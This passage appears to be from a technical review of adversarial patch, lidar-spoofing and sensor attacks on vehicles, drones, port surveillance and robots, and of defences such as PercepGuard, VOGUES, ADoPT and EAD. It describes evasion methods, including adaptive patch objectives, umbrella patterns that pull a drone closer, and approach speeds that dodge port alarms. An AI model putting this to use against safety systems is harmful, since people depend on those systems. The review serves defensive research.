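In dashcam video, the car ahead typically has a wide box that stays near the middle of the picture. A pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that starts near the middle and drifts towards the edge as the camera car approaches. One frame often isn't enough to tell whether a label is right. A "person" in the middle of the picture could be someone crossing in front of the camera car while it is stationary, or a mislabelled car driving ahead of it while it is moving. Over several frames, the person crosses the picture while the car stays in the middle.

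Man and colleagues trained the network on real driving video from the United States, with five classes of road user. It raised false alarms for about 5% of unattacked objects, so false alarms could be frequent on a busy street. The network needed only five frames to reach its full accuracy. Those frames covered nearly a second of movement in the test videos, which had five frames a second, though Man and colleagues equate five frames to 0.17 seconds, based on 30 frames a second.

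To test PercepGuard, the team digitally added patches to cars to make the detector label them as people. Patches optimised only against the detector fooled it on 83% to 93% of cars, and PercepGuard caught over 99% of these cases. An adaptive attacker, who has the weights of both networks, looks for a sequence of changes Δ that fools them together:

minimise ‖Δ‖ + 100 · L_class(Δ) + 100 · L_track(Δ)

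L_class falls as the detector gets closer to outputting the label "person", and L_track falls as the recurrent network gets closer to classifying the track as a person's. With patches 20 pixels wide in a 416-pixel picture, PercepGuard still caught 98.7% of the misclassified cars. With patches 60 pixels wide, large enough to cover the back of most cars, it caught 85.7%, and 12.6% of all attempts fooled the detector without triggering an alarm.

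The patch can achieve this just by making a wide box tall, without moving it. A car followed at a constant distance hardly moves in the picture, and neither does a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car.

### What the car's own speed adds

Those two cases look alike on camera, but the car carrying the camera is moving in only one of them. Man and colleagues therefore made a second version of PercepGuard that also uses the car's velocity and the object's velocity relative to the car. The network can then learn that a tall box in the middle of the picture is plausible for a pedestrian when the car has stopped, but not when it is travelling at 50 km/h.

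The table shows the share of misclassified cars that PercepGuard caught when the attacker knew about the defence. In the second row, the attacker could alter everything in the scene except the sky.

| What the attacker could alter | Boxes only, real driving video | Boxes and velocities, simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A patch 60 pixels wide | 85.7% | 99.4% |
| Most of the scene | 42.4% | 96.9% |

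The two columns come from different data, so speed may not explain all of the improvement. The simulated data had only three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs), which are easier to tell apart than cars, trucks and buses. The false-alarm rate on the simulated data was also higher, at 8%.

Better evidence comes from tests in which the attacker could falsify sensors besides the camera. PercepGuard caught 97.9% of misclassified cars when the attacker controlled the camera and the lidar, which supplies the relative velocity. It caught 85.3% when the attacker controlled the camera and the car's speed sensor, and 72.7% when the attacker controlled all three. The relative velocity adds little because the network can already infer it from how fast the box grows. Most of the protection comes from the speed sensor, which a pattern on another car cannot affect.

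In physical tests, the team mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck, or projected patterns onto the truck from the car behind. When PercepGuard used speed data, it caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the monitor showed pictures of people while the vehicles moved at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

The adaptive part of this test was easy for the defence. The patches fooled the detector in fewer than half of the attempts, and they corresponded to the smallest size in the simulations, which had rarely evaded even the version without speed data. The network was trained on simulated driving. In the team's test on real driving video, a network trained that way raised false alarms for 17% of objects. A network that raises many alarms will catch many attacks, so the 43 catches are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate from the same roads.

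### Matching body parts to boxes

PercepGuard needs a wrong label to detect. In tracker hijacking, the label stays right while false boxes pull the track away from the real object. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, tested PercepGuard on hijacked tracks that resembled lane changes, and it caught none of them. Their own defence, VOGUES, checks whether each tracked object has a body in the right place:

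1. It crops each person or vehicle out of the frame.
2. A pose-estimation network marks the parts it can find, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers.
3. VOGUES draws a box round each set of parts and tries to pair it with exactly one tracker box of the same class. The two must share at least half of the total area they cover. If any box or body is left over, it raises an alarm.
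4. If everything matches, a recurrent network predicts how the parts should move and raises an alarm if the actual movement is too different.

If an attack shifts a pedestrian's track to the left, the tracker's box contains no body and the pedestrian's body has no box, so the matching fails. The same test catches attacks that delete an object from the tracker's output. It doesn't catch realistic pictures of objects, because those show body parts too.

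VOGUES caught 99.5% of digital attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles when the attackers did not know about the defence. The rates were identical for four types of attack, which suggests that perturbations aimed at the detector or tracker had no effect on the pose network. In physical tests, VOGUES caught every attack on pedestrians and about 91% of those on vehicles. It raised false alarms on 1.8% of driving samples and 3.0% of surveillance samples.

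An adaptive attacker has to move the body parts along with the box. Muller and colleagues found that such an attack always succeeds when the size of the perturbation is unlimited. On average, the perturbation had to be 22% stronger than in the ordinary attack when the defence left out the movement check in step 4, and 50% stronger when it included the check. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 30, which the detailed results do not support. The perturbations were conspicuous, though, changing the average pixel by 127 brightness steps out of 255.

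In 40 simulated videos where the team restricted the attack to surfaces a projector could reach, about 85% of adaptive attacks still achieved their goal without raising an alarm. VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that succeeded with a real projector, but that projector was a small portable one, too dim to reproduce the pattern fully. The team estimated that an adequate projector would cost about $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 in daylight. The main obstacle for the attacker in these tests was therefore the projector's brightness, which would not limit a printed pattern because daylight illuminates it.

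### An umbrella that passes for a person

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested both defences against printed patterns that target person-following drones. Such a drone judges distance from the size of the box its tracker draws around the person, and moves to keep that size constant. A pattern on the person's umbrella makes the box shrink, so the drone comes closer. If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone roughly halves its distance.

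The team made an ordinary version of the attack and one optimised for consistency. The second version is designed to produce a false box that has a person's proportions and shrinks gradually, as if the person were walking away. Against VOGUES, it is also designed to make an object detector and a pose network agree with the tracker. The attacker had white-box access to all of these models. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm on recorded video, averaged over four trackers.

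| What the drone was following | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| A person, no attack | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A person with an ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Attack without the consistency aim | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack optimised for consistency | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The attack lost little effectiveness when it was also optimised to pass consistency checks. The team scored each attack by the share of frames in which the tracker confidently placed a small enough box inside the umbrella, averaged over several thresholds. The ordinary attack scored 53.6%, the version optimised against PercepGuard 57.3%, and the one optimised against VOGUES 48.0%.

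The result for PercepGuard is less damaging than it looks, partly because Xie and colleagues used the released network, which takes only bounding boxes as input and no speed data. PercepGuard was also built for a different attack, in which the attacker tries to get a car classified as a pedestrian. In this attack a real pedestrian is holding the umbrella, so the label and the box's position are correct and only the box's size is wrong.

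Speed data would probably help, but it would not expose the attack when the drone flies slowly. As a drone flies towards someone standing still, the person's image should grow. A box that stays the same size implies that the person is moving away as fast as the drone is approaching. If the drone is flying at 8 metres a second, the person would have to be sprinting, which a check could flag. At 1.5 metres a second, the person would only have to be walking, yet the drone would close from 10 metres to 1 metre in six seconds. A direct measurement of distance would reveal the attack at either speed.

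VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off more often. An umbrella hides the body parts that VOGUES needs, whatever is printed on it. Loosening the check to allow umbrellas would make it miss even more attacks. Results ranged from 32% to 78% across the four trackers, and for one of them the attack triggered slightly more alarms than an ordinary umbrella did. The alarm could still be useful if the drone responded by keeping its distance, although the drone would then often stop following people in the rain.

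Xie and colleagues tested a modified version of VOGUES. The original was designed to check many tracked objects at once, but the drone trackers follow only one, so the team changed how it matches boxes. They also trained their own movement check, because VOGUES's designers had not released theirs. The original might do better, but the rebuilt version caught 88.8% of ordinary attacks with few false alarms on people without umbrellas, so a faulty reconstruction is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

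Xie and colleagues also tested VisionGuard, a 2024 defence that monitors the vehicle's own movement. It predicts the vehicle's speed from recent values and raises an alarm when the actual speed deviates too much. The defence relies on attacks on a detector working in some frames and failing in others, which makes the vehicle move erratically. In a simulated flight, the umbrella attack triggered no alarm at any threshold they tried, including some at which normal following triggered one. The tracker's output changed smoothly, so the drone flew smoothly towards the attacker. The test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long, so it shows a weakness in the approach but gives no reliable detection rate.

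The same team fooled three commercial drones, but with a pattern they had not optimised for consistency. It is therefore unknown whether a consistent pattern would work on a drone whose tracker the attacker cannot inspect.

### Lidar objects without a past

An attacker who fires laser pulses at a lidar can add up to about 200 false points to a scan, enough to make a detector report a car a few metres ahead. A real car would normally have been visible in earlier scans, so the object's history is worth checking here too.

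*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this difference in a defence called 3D-TC2. 3D-TC2 predicts a map of the current scene from the previous 20 scans, much as AdvIT predicts a video frame from earlier ones. The map is a grid seen from above, and a motion-prediction network assigns each cell a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 then places the detector's boxes on this grid and raises an alarm if the most common class inside a box differs from the detector's label. A false car that has just appeared will usually cover cells that the network predicted to be background.

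The team inserted false objects 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car in 362 scans. The table gives the range of results across two lidar detectors. The last column shows how often the prediction was right for real objects within 8 metres.

| Object | False objects caught | Grid cells inside real objects' boxes with the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98–99% | 85–86% |
| Pedestrian | 47–57% | 56–58% |
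| Cyclist | 46–95% | 1–3% |

The result for cars is good, but the 95% for cyclists is misleading because the motion network rarely recognises a cyclist. Nearly any box labelled "cyclist" will not match the map, so the check would probably flag most real cyclists too.

Each false object appeared in a single scan. A tracker that waits for several matching detections would ignore such an object anyway, so the test covers the case where the check is least needed. You et al. left to future work attacks that keep a false object in place over many scans, which gives it a history of detections. They also expect 3D-TC2 to miss a real object that an attack has hidden from the start, because its absence is consistent from scan to scan.

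In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue that boxes are a poor basis for such checks because detectors often miss small objects or draw loose boxes round them. ADoPT uses the lidar points instead. It estimates how the points moved between scans, shifts the old points to where they should be now, and lays them over the new scan. It then groups neighbouring points into clusters. A cluster that contains only new points has no match among the old ones, so ADoPT treats it as false.

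False points can distort the estimate of motion, because the algorithm may match a real point in the old scan to a false one in the new scan. ADoPT therefore chooses the motion that minimises

α · (mismatch between the shifted old points and the new scan) + β · (differences in motion within each cluster)

The second term penalises splitting an object, so a few real points cannot easily leave it to join a false object nearby.

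ADoPT caught over 85% of attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean scans. In the same tests, 3D-TC2 raised false alarms on 16% to 21% of clean scans. CARLO, an older defence that checks whether laser beams pass through a supposedly solid object, did little better than chance against dense groups of false points. It caught 48% to 49% of attacks and raised false alarms on 47% of clean scans. Even ADoPT's false-alarm rate is high for a car. The lidar in these recordings made about 20 scans a second, so a rate just under 10% could mean nearly two false alarms a second.

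Some real objects also have no tracking history. A child who runs out from behind a parked van, for example, was hidden from the lidar until that moment, and a car that ignored every object without a history might hit the child. You et al. recommend giving priority to avoiding a collision when the check may be wrong, although a false object can then still cause an emergency stop.

### Motion that the attacker has to perform

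All these checks, apart from PercepGuard with speed data, take the object's motion from the sensor under attack, so the attacker can falsify both the class and the motion. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a check that takes them from different sensors. A camera on the shore classifies boats approaching a port, and a radar measures how they move. The threat is an uncrewed boat carrying explosives, disguised as a fishing boat, yacht or speedboat.

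Paint and patches can change the camera's label without changing the radar track, so an attacker who wants the track to fit the label has to make the boat move like the vessel it imitates. An attacker against PercepGuard does not have to change how the car moves, because a patch can change the shape of the car's bounding box.

Reifschneider first tested digital patches on pictures of boats. The patches hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat is easy to flag because the radar detects something where the camera detects nothing. It is harder to flag a disguised boat, since both sensors detect it and the detector labels it harmless. Reifschneider therefore assumed that the disguise works and tested only the motion checks.

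There are two of these. One flags a boat that is too fast for its class. The other flags a boat that is closing on the port too fast for its class. If a boat travels at speed v and its heading is at an angle θ to the direct line to the port, then

closing rate = v · cos θ

Leisure boats often pass a port quickly but rarely head straight for it at speed, so the limit on closing rate can be much lower than the limit on speed. For boats that the camera labels as recreational, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Because no public radar tracks of attacks exist, Reifschneider set both limits using only harmless traffic, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

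For the same reason, each attack was a replay that began with a real boat's recorded approach and then switched to a simulated straight run at constant speed. The table shows the share of these runs that each check flagged when the boat had a recreational label and the run began within 4 nautical miles of the port. The false-alarm rates are for all classes of boat.

| Check | False alarms | 10 knots | 15 knots | 20 knots | 30 knots |
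|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 96% |
| Closing rate | 4.3% | 27% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Either | 4.9% | 27% | 93% | 94% | 99% |

At 15 and 20 knots, the boat is below the speed limit but well above the limit on closing rate. At 10 knots it is below both, and the remaining alarms come from the recorded part of the track, so they are false alarms.

The false-alarm rate was 4.9% overall but 12.3% (31 of 253 encounters) for recreational boats, the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker. The recorded approaches used to build the replays came closer to the port than most, and the closing-rate check flagged 31% of them. A busy marina could produce more alarms than a port's guards can investigate.

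The camera's label contributed less than the check's design suggests, and most of the benefit came from measuring how fast a boat approaches the port. When Reifschneider applied one closing-rate limit to every class of boat, detection at 15 and 20 knots fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The label seemed to matter more for sailing boats. With the shared limit, their detection fell from nine out of nine replays to none, but those replays came from only five trips.

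The data are also cleaner than a real radar's. The tracks come from transponders that report a ship's own position, and many small boats don't carry one. The study assumes that the system always matches each camera detection to the right track, which may be difficult in a crowded harbour. The simulated runs do not include gradual acceleration or weaving, and the results in the table come from only about 100 replays per speed. These results are better evidence for the relative value of the two checks than for how many attacks a real port would catch.

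An attacker who knows the limits can avoid an alarm by staying below both, but will take longer to arrive. At a closing rate of 10.9 knots, a boat 6 nautical miles out needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, compared with about 11 minutes for a direct run at 30 knots. The extra 20 minutes give the port's other defences a chance to identify the boat. An attacker can also approach indirectly and turn towards the port at the last moment. In one set of replays of this tactic, the checks flagged 92% of the boats, but the median warning was only half a minute.

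## Agents that choose where to look

The port's camera and radar stay in place and rely on a boat's own behaviour to reveal it. A camera that can move could instead go to an angle from which an adversarial patch no longer works. But that angle isn't known in advance, and a random move may lead to one that is just as bad. Two related defences address this by learning where to look next.

### The loop in Embodied Active Defense

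Wu and colleagues designed Embodied Active Defense (EAD) for a camera that can view an object from a range of angles. The system repeats four steps:

1. The camera takes a picture o(t) from its current angle s(t).
2. A perception model f combines the picture with the belief b(t − 1), a running summary of the earlier pictures. It outputs a prediction ŷ(t) and an updated belief b(t).
3. A movement policy π uses the updated belief to choose a rotation a(t).
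4. The camera turns, so its next angle is s(t + 1) = s(t) + a(t).

In symbols, the two networks compute

ŷ(t), b(t) = f(o(t), b(t − 1))

a(t) = π(b(t))

Models that take glimpses of a single photograph also choose where to look next, but all their glimpses come from the same pixels. Each of EAD's pictures shows the object from a new angle and so can contain information that the earlier ones lack.

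The main version of EAD recognises faces. An existing, unmodified recognition network reduces each picture to 512 numbers. A transformer then combines the numbers from all the pictures so far and proposes the next rotation. EAD takes four pictures before giving its final answer.

Wu and colleagues first trained the perception model on pictures from random camera movements, because an untrained perception model gives the movement policy useless feedback. They then trained both networks together in a differentiable simulator, which lets the training algorithm calculate how a slightly different turn would have changed the next picture and therefore the prediction error. The algorithm adjusts the policy towards turns that reduce the error. The team added a patch of random coloured noise to 40% of the training data.

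### What a view is worth

Wu and colleagues explain the choice of movement in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the system gives each possible label y a probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after an observation O:

H(Y | O) = Σ p(o) H(Y | O = o)

The difference, H(Y) − H(Y | O), is the information gain. In EAD, both terms also depend on the current belief, since a view adds less information if the system already has similar ones.

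Suppose someone in patterned glasses approaches a gate, and after one picture the system gives a 50% chance that the person is Anna and a 50% chance that it is Ben, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The camera can turn slightly, to a view that indicates the right person 60% of the time, or further, to one that does so 90% of the time.

| Next view | Points to the right person | Remaining uncertainty | Information gain |
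|---|---|---|---|
| Slight turn | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Larger turn | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A policy that maximises the information gain at each step makes the larger turn. Wu and colleagues call this greedy informative exploration. They prove that training with a contrastive loss leads to this policy, provided the network and the training data are unlimited. A contrastive loss rewards the system for matching pictures of a scene to the right label among several. The face-recognition version used an ordinary classification loss, which also encourages this policy because its average can never fall below the conditional entropy.

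The proof doesn't guarantee that the system will resist an attack. The 90% in the example describes how reliable the view was in training. Suppose Ben's glasses make him look like Anna from that angle. The system raises Anna's probability to 90% and its uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, just as it would if he were Anna. Training with the true labels helps, because the loss penalises confident mistakes and the policy can learn to avoid views that cause them. But it can learn this only from the patches and views used in training.

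### Which part of EAD does the work

To test EAD, Wu and colleagues used a generative model to turn photographs of celebrities into 3D heads, then added adversarial glasses that covered 8% of the picture. An impersonation attack makes the wearer match another person, while a dodging attack stops the wearer from matching their own photograph. The team tested each attack on 100 pairs of identities.

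Three of the attacks did not account for 3D changes of viewpoint, although one used EOT over 2D changes such as rotation and lighting. Another attack averaged over 3D viewpoints up to 15 degrees from straight ahead, and an adaptive attack extended this one to account for the defence. The table shows the impersonation success rate per pair as the team added the parts of EAD one at a time.

| System | Three attacks not built for 3D views | Attack built for 3D views | Adaptive attack |
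|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99–100% | 98% | 98% |
| Random movement, simple combination of views | 4–8% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Random movement, learned combination | 18–22% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Learned movement added | 3–7% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Training with noise patches added | 3–5% | 7.2% | 8.3% |

Random movement defeated the attacks that were not built for 3D views. These patches depended so heavily on one angle that almost any turn disrupted them, which makes them a poor test of the value of choosing a view. The 3D attack is a much better test, and it still succeeded 76.8% of the time against random movement with a simple combination of views.

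Learning how to combine the views cut that rate by more than half, but it made the three simpler attacks more successful. Wu and colleagues do not explain why. A bad first view may stay in the model's belief and affect how the model interprets later views, much as one altered frame can corrupt a video classifier's memory.

The next step provides the clearest evidence that choosing where to look helps. Replacing random movement with learned movement reduced the 3D attack's success rate from 30.8% to 11.3%. Both versions learned to combine views, and neither had trained on patches, so the difference comes mainly from where the camera went. The effect of training on noise patches is less certain. The drop from 11.3% to 7.2% corresponds to 11 and 7 successes in 97 pairs, which could easily be chance. For the adaptive attack, the drop corresponds to 15 and 8 successes in 96 pairs, which is stronger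 evidence but still a small number of cases.

The undefended success rate for impersonation with the 3D attack is 98% in this comparison but 89% in the paper's main results, which seem to have swapped the impersonation and dodging figures. Whichever figure is correct, the later reductions are much larger than this difference.

EAD was weaker against dodging. The 3D attack succeeded on 13.7% of pairs and the adaptive attack on 22.1%. When the glasses covered 12% of the picture instead of 8%, the 3D attack's success rate rose to 34.8%. On faces without adversarial glasses, EAD was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the undefended network. Random movement with a simple combination of views scored 90.4%, so nearly all of this improvement comes from the extra pictures.

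The team also tested EAD on 360 simulated street scenes with patches on billboards. The patches reduced a detector's mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. EAD raised it to about 39.4, recovering roughly half of the loss.

### Planning several moves ahead

EAD plans only one view ahead, and it often returned to angles it had already tried. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), including several of EAD's designers, therefore developed REIN-EAD in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. REIN-EAD plans a whole sequence of movements and aims to minimise the uncertainty left after the last picture, even if some earlier pictures add little.

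The camera at the gate has 1 bit of uncertainty and can move twice more. Each of the next two views to the right points to the correct person 70% of the time. The first view to the left does so only 55% of the time, but the second does so 95%. A greedy policy turns right first because that gains 0.12 bits, compared with 0.01 for turning left. If the views' errors are independent, two moves to the right leave 0.78 bits of uncertainty, while two moves to the left leave less than 0.3.

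Yang and colleagues prove that the best policy for the whole sequence gains at least as much information as the greedy one. This is true almost by definition, since the best policy can't be worse than any other. The proof doesn't show that training will find the best policy.

REIN-EAD learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries movements and receives a reward for good ones. It doesn't need a differentiable simulator, and the team could extend the sequence from four pictures to 16. With L(t) as the error in the prediction after picture t, the reward for each step is

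r(t) = L(t − 1) − γ · L(t)

The factor γ, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.95, gives slightly less weight to later steps. When the rewards are added up with this weighting, all the intermediate errors cancel, leaving

total reward = L(0) − γ^H · L(H)

where H is the last step. The policy therefore receives feedback after every movement, but its total reward depends only on the first and last errors. Since the policy can't affect the first error, it does best by making the final prediction as accurate as possible.

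The team also tried rewarding the policy for reducing uncertainty, without using the true labels. The 3D impersonation attack then succeeded on 11.4% of pairs, compared with 7.4% for the version that used labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that the label-free reward encourages confident but wrong predictions, as in the example of Ben's glasses. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference is only about four pairs, which is weak evidence for it.

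REIN-EAD also replaces EAD's random-noise training patches with patches that Yang and colleagues optimised against the recognition network before training began. They could reuse these patches throughout training, which takes much less computation than designing new ones at every step.

The table compares the two complete systems on faces, with success rates per pair.

| Attack | EAD | REIN-EAD |
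|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, 3D attack | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Impersonation, adaptive attack | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Dodging, 3D attack | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Dodging, adaptive attack | 22.1% | 8.2% |

Planning ahead made no measurable difference against the 3D attack. The adaptive attack, against which REIN-EAD looks better, succeeded less often than the ordinary 3D one. An attacker who knows about a defence can always use the ordinary patch anyway, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least 7.4% of the time for impersonation and 13.5% for dodging. Yang and colleagues also give worst-case rates of 7.4% and 14.4%, which are fairer to compare with EAD's.

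Another test used 3D scans of real objects in 176 categories, with 1,192 objects that were not in the training data. The patch covered a fifth of the object's bounding box as seen from the front. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side, and vertically from level with the object to directly above it.

| Attack | No defence | REIN-EAD |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single view | 100% | 3.2% |
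| White-box, EOT over flat changes | 93.7% | 4.2% |
| White-box, 3D views from the camera's full range | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 29.0% |

The three white-box attacks targeted the classifier without its defence. The adaptive attack targeted both together, and its success rate of 29% was nearly seven times that of the best of the others. That figure is therefore the best available estimate of how REIN-EAD performs against an informed attacker. Passive defences, which try to remove the patch or make the classifier less sensitive to it, did worse in the same test, where adaptive attacks on them succeeded on 45% to 100% of objects.

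This test does not show how much of the protection came from learned movement, because it has no comparison with random movement. From 90 degrees to one side, a patch on the front of a box-shaped object is edge-on to the camera and almost invisible, so a camera that simply circled the object might also have done well.

### How hard the tests were

The usual attack on EAD would follow the gradient from the final prediction back through every picture, camera angle and movement decision, which takes nearly 90 gigabytes of memory for four pictures. In their main adaptive attack, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the learned policy with random movements from the camera's full range, and optimised the patch to cause an error in the final prediction on average.

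They also tried three other adaptive attacks. One was meant to corrupt the belief, and another to make the policy keep the camera still. The last followed the exact gradients through all four pictures, recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The table gives success rates per pair.

| How the attacker treated EAD | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over random movements | 22.1% | 8.3% |
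| Corrupted the belief | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Kept the camera still | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Followed the exact gradients | 15.8% | 7.3% |

The exact gradients produced a weaker attack than gradients based on random movements, although they should have produced the strongest one because they reflect what EAD does. Wu and colleagues suggest that the exact gradients became too small or too large during backpropagation through the four pictures, which would have disrupted the optimisation. If so, the low success rate is weak evidence for the defence, as it was for the earlier defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

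The attack also ran for only 150 steps, with ten sampled views at each step. A longer attack using the less noisy gradients that Sitawarin and colleagues used against random transformations might do considerably better.

Averaging over random movements also optimises the patch for angles that EAD may rarely choose. An attacker could instead run EAD with the current patch, record the angles it chooses, improve the patch for those angles and repeat. Sato and colleagues used this approach to keep their road patch working as the car drifted. The approach doesn't need gradients through the movement policy, so it would avoid the problem with the exact attack. Neither team reports trying it against EAD.

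The gap in the tests is larger for REIN-EAD. Yang and colleagues could not extend the exact-gradient attack to 16 pictures, so the adaptive results come from random movements and from separate attacks on the belief and the policy. For car detection in a driving simulator, they list no adaptive attack on the complete system. Patches on the sides of cars reduced the detector's average precision from 81 to between 28 and 39, and REIN-EAD restored it to between 82 and 83. But such a result can change greatly when the attack takes the defence into account, as the object-classification test shows.

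In the face tests, the camera could turn about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down, but the 3D attack's patch was designed for only 15 degrees in each direction, or about three-quarters of the positions the camera could reach. This may explain why random movement did so little against it, and a learned policy could have gained an advantage by moving to the remaining quarter. The main adaptive attack covered the whole range. Its success rate against the complete EAD was only slightly higher than the 3D attack's for impersonation (8.3% compared with 7.2%), but clearly higher for dodging (22.1% compared with 13.7%). The 3D attack's narrow range thus seems to explain part of EAD's success against dodging, but not most of its success against impersonation.

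Yang and colleagues say they limited the camera's angles in the face tests to stop the system from "cheating" by turning to where it could no longer see the patch. The limit makes it easier to tell whether the system can cope with a visible patch. But a real robot can walk round to the side of a sign, and this may be one of the best reasons to let it choose its view. The face tests may therefore underestimate the benefit of movement.

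Random noise patches cannot in practice cover every adversarial patch, although EAD's designers also argue that they would if the training set included enough of them. A patch that covers 10% of a 112-by-112-pixel picture contains about 1,250 pixels, or 3,760 colour values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a random patch comes within 0.1 of a given adversarial patch at every value is at most 0.2^3,760, or about 1 in 10^2,600. Noise patches may still teach the system to rely less on a region that contains no useful information, which would be a more modest reason for using them. Yang and colleagues themselves moved to optimised patches because random sampling was inefficient.

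All the tests took place in simulation. The face simulator builds each head from a single photograph, so the generative model partly fills in the sides of the face. The simulated camera also turns immediately and exactly as instructed, while the head stays still. At a real gate, the camera would need time to move, and the person might turn away or walk on. EAD's calculations take about 12 milliseconds, so moving the camera would probably cause most of the delay.

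Some of REIN-EAD's failures would occur with a real camera too. When a patch covered the face of a green doll, the system kept classifying the doll as broccoli. A patch on a half-eaten apple left the system uncertain even after its last view, apparently because the missing bite made the apple hard to recognise even without the patch. Moving the camera helps only if some reachable view shows enough of the object.

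No independent team appears to have published an attempt to break EAD or REIN-EAD, so the results for both systems should be considered provisional. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) presents EAD as an active alternative to defences that find and remove patches. It describes EAD as a defence for navigation, although EAD's own tests only changed the camera's angle and didn't require it to navigate.

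### Robots that move to do a job

Most robots move to complete a task and get new views only as a side effect. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on such agents in simulated houses. Each agent starts at a random place, walks towards the object it needs, and answers a question such as which room the chessboard is in. It bases its answer on a series of recent views, so altering one object in one view may not change the answer.

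The attack first calculates how strongly each view contributed to the right answer and selects the three most important. It then alters the colours or shapes of all the relevant objects in those views. In the chessboard example, it altered the sofa and the laptop, because the agent had used these to work out that it was in the living room. Objects in the most influential views change most. To keep the changes effective as the agent moves, Liu and colleagues also averaged over five viewpoints spread across a half-circle around each object. They report that the attack outperformed earlier 3D attacks that ignored the agent's path.

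This method could also threaten an agent that deliberately looks for informative views. The more its answer depends on a few good views, the fewer the attacker has to spoil. The agent's defence is its ability to find other good views after an attack has spoiled the first ones. The attacker has to predict where it will look for them.

Robot arms with a camera on the wrist move much closer to objects than a walking agent does. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Patch* that flat patches often lose their effect on such robots, because a patch looks smaller and distorted when the camera views it from the side. This supports the idea that ordinary movement gives some protection, but the team then designed an attack that exploits the robot's movement.

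They put an adversarial pattern on a 3D model of a mustard bottle and placed it near the tomato soup can that a simulated robot was supposed to reach. The pattern was meant to steer the robot towards the bottle, by minimising

L = (1 − cos α) + 0.1 · d

Here, α is the angle between the gripper's intended direction and the direction to the bottle, and d is the distance between the gripper's next position and the bottle. A second, smaller term shifted the network's attention from the can to the bottle. If the attack works, each movement keeps the bottle in the camera's view, so the next picture is likely to contain the pattern too.

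Lee and colleagues optimised the pattern with EOT, but took the viewpoints from short runs of the real control policy and repeated those runs as the pattern changed. They optimised the coarse pattern for distant views first, then refined the detail for closer ones. They report that the object works from varied viewpoints, on control policies whose details the attacker does not know, and on a real robot. A similar procedure would be a much harder test for EAD than averaging over random movements.

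Recent attacks also target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a fixed camera viewed a real robot arm from above. A printed patch 18 centimetres wide reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials for each condition. Because the camera stayed still, the arm's movements never gave the model a different angle on the patch.

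Another attack could stop a robot altogether. In a demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the experimenters placed a printed patch in the camera's view. The arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. A view without the patch would therefore have ended the attack, but if the only camera is on the arm, the stopped arm can't move it to get such a view.

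Extra cameras don't solve the problem if they also have the adversarial object in view. The table shows how much an attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reduced robots' success rates, by the number of cameras with the object in view.

| Cameras that could see the object | Drop in task success |
|---|---|
| One | 14–19 points |
| Two | 25–31 points |
| Three | 31–40 points |

The object did more damage through a wrist camera (16 to 21 points) than through the camera above the robot (12 to 15 points). The paper suggests this is because the wrist cameras provide more of the information the task requires. As with the agents in simulated houses, attacking the most useful views does the most damage. On a real two-armed robot, the attack reduced success at picking up a roller from 55% to 23% with one control model and from 76% to 36% with another.

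Attackers can also prepare a single patch for several cameras and robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch designed to account for how two cameras see it at the same time. The attacker places it near the target object and doesn't have to redesign it for each task. The paper reports strong effects on five control policies in closed-loop tests, including some that the attacker had no access to.

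Defences for these models have so far made less use of movement than EAD does. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the control model's responses to locate a suspicious region and decide how to clean it up, then repeats the check as the task continues. With this defence, robots completed 38% to 55% of their tasks under four different attacks. RECLAIM uses the images the task provides and does not move the camera to get better ones. A robot with a wrist camera would have to interrupt its task to view the patch from another side.

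## Challenging the scene with unpredictable signals

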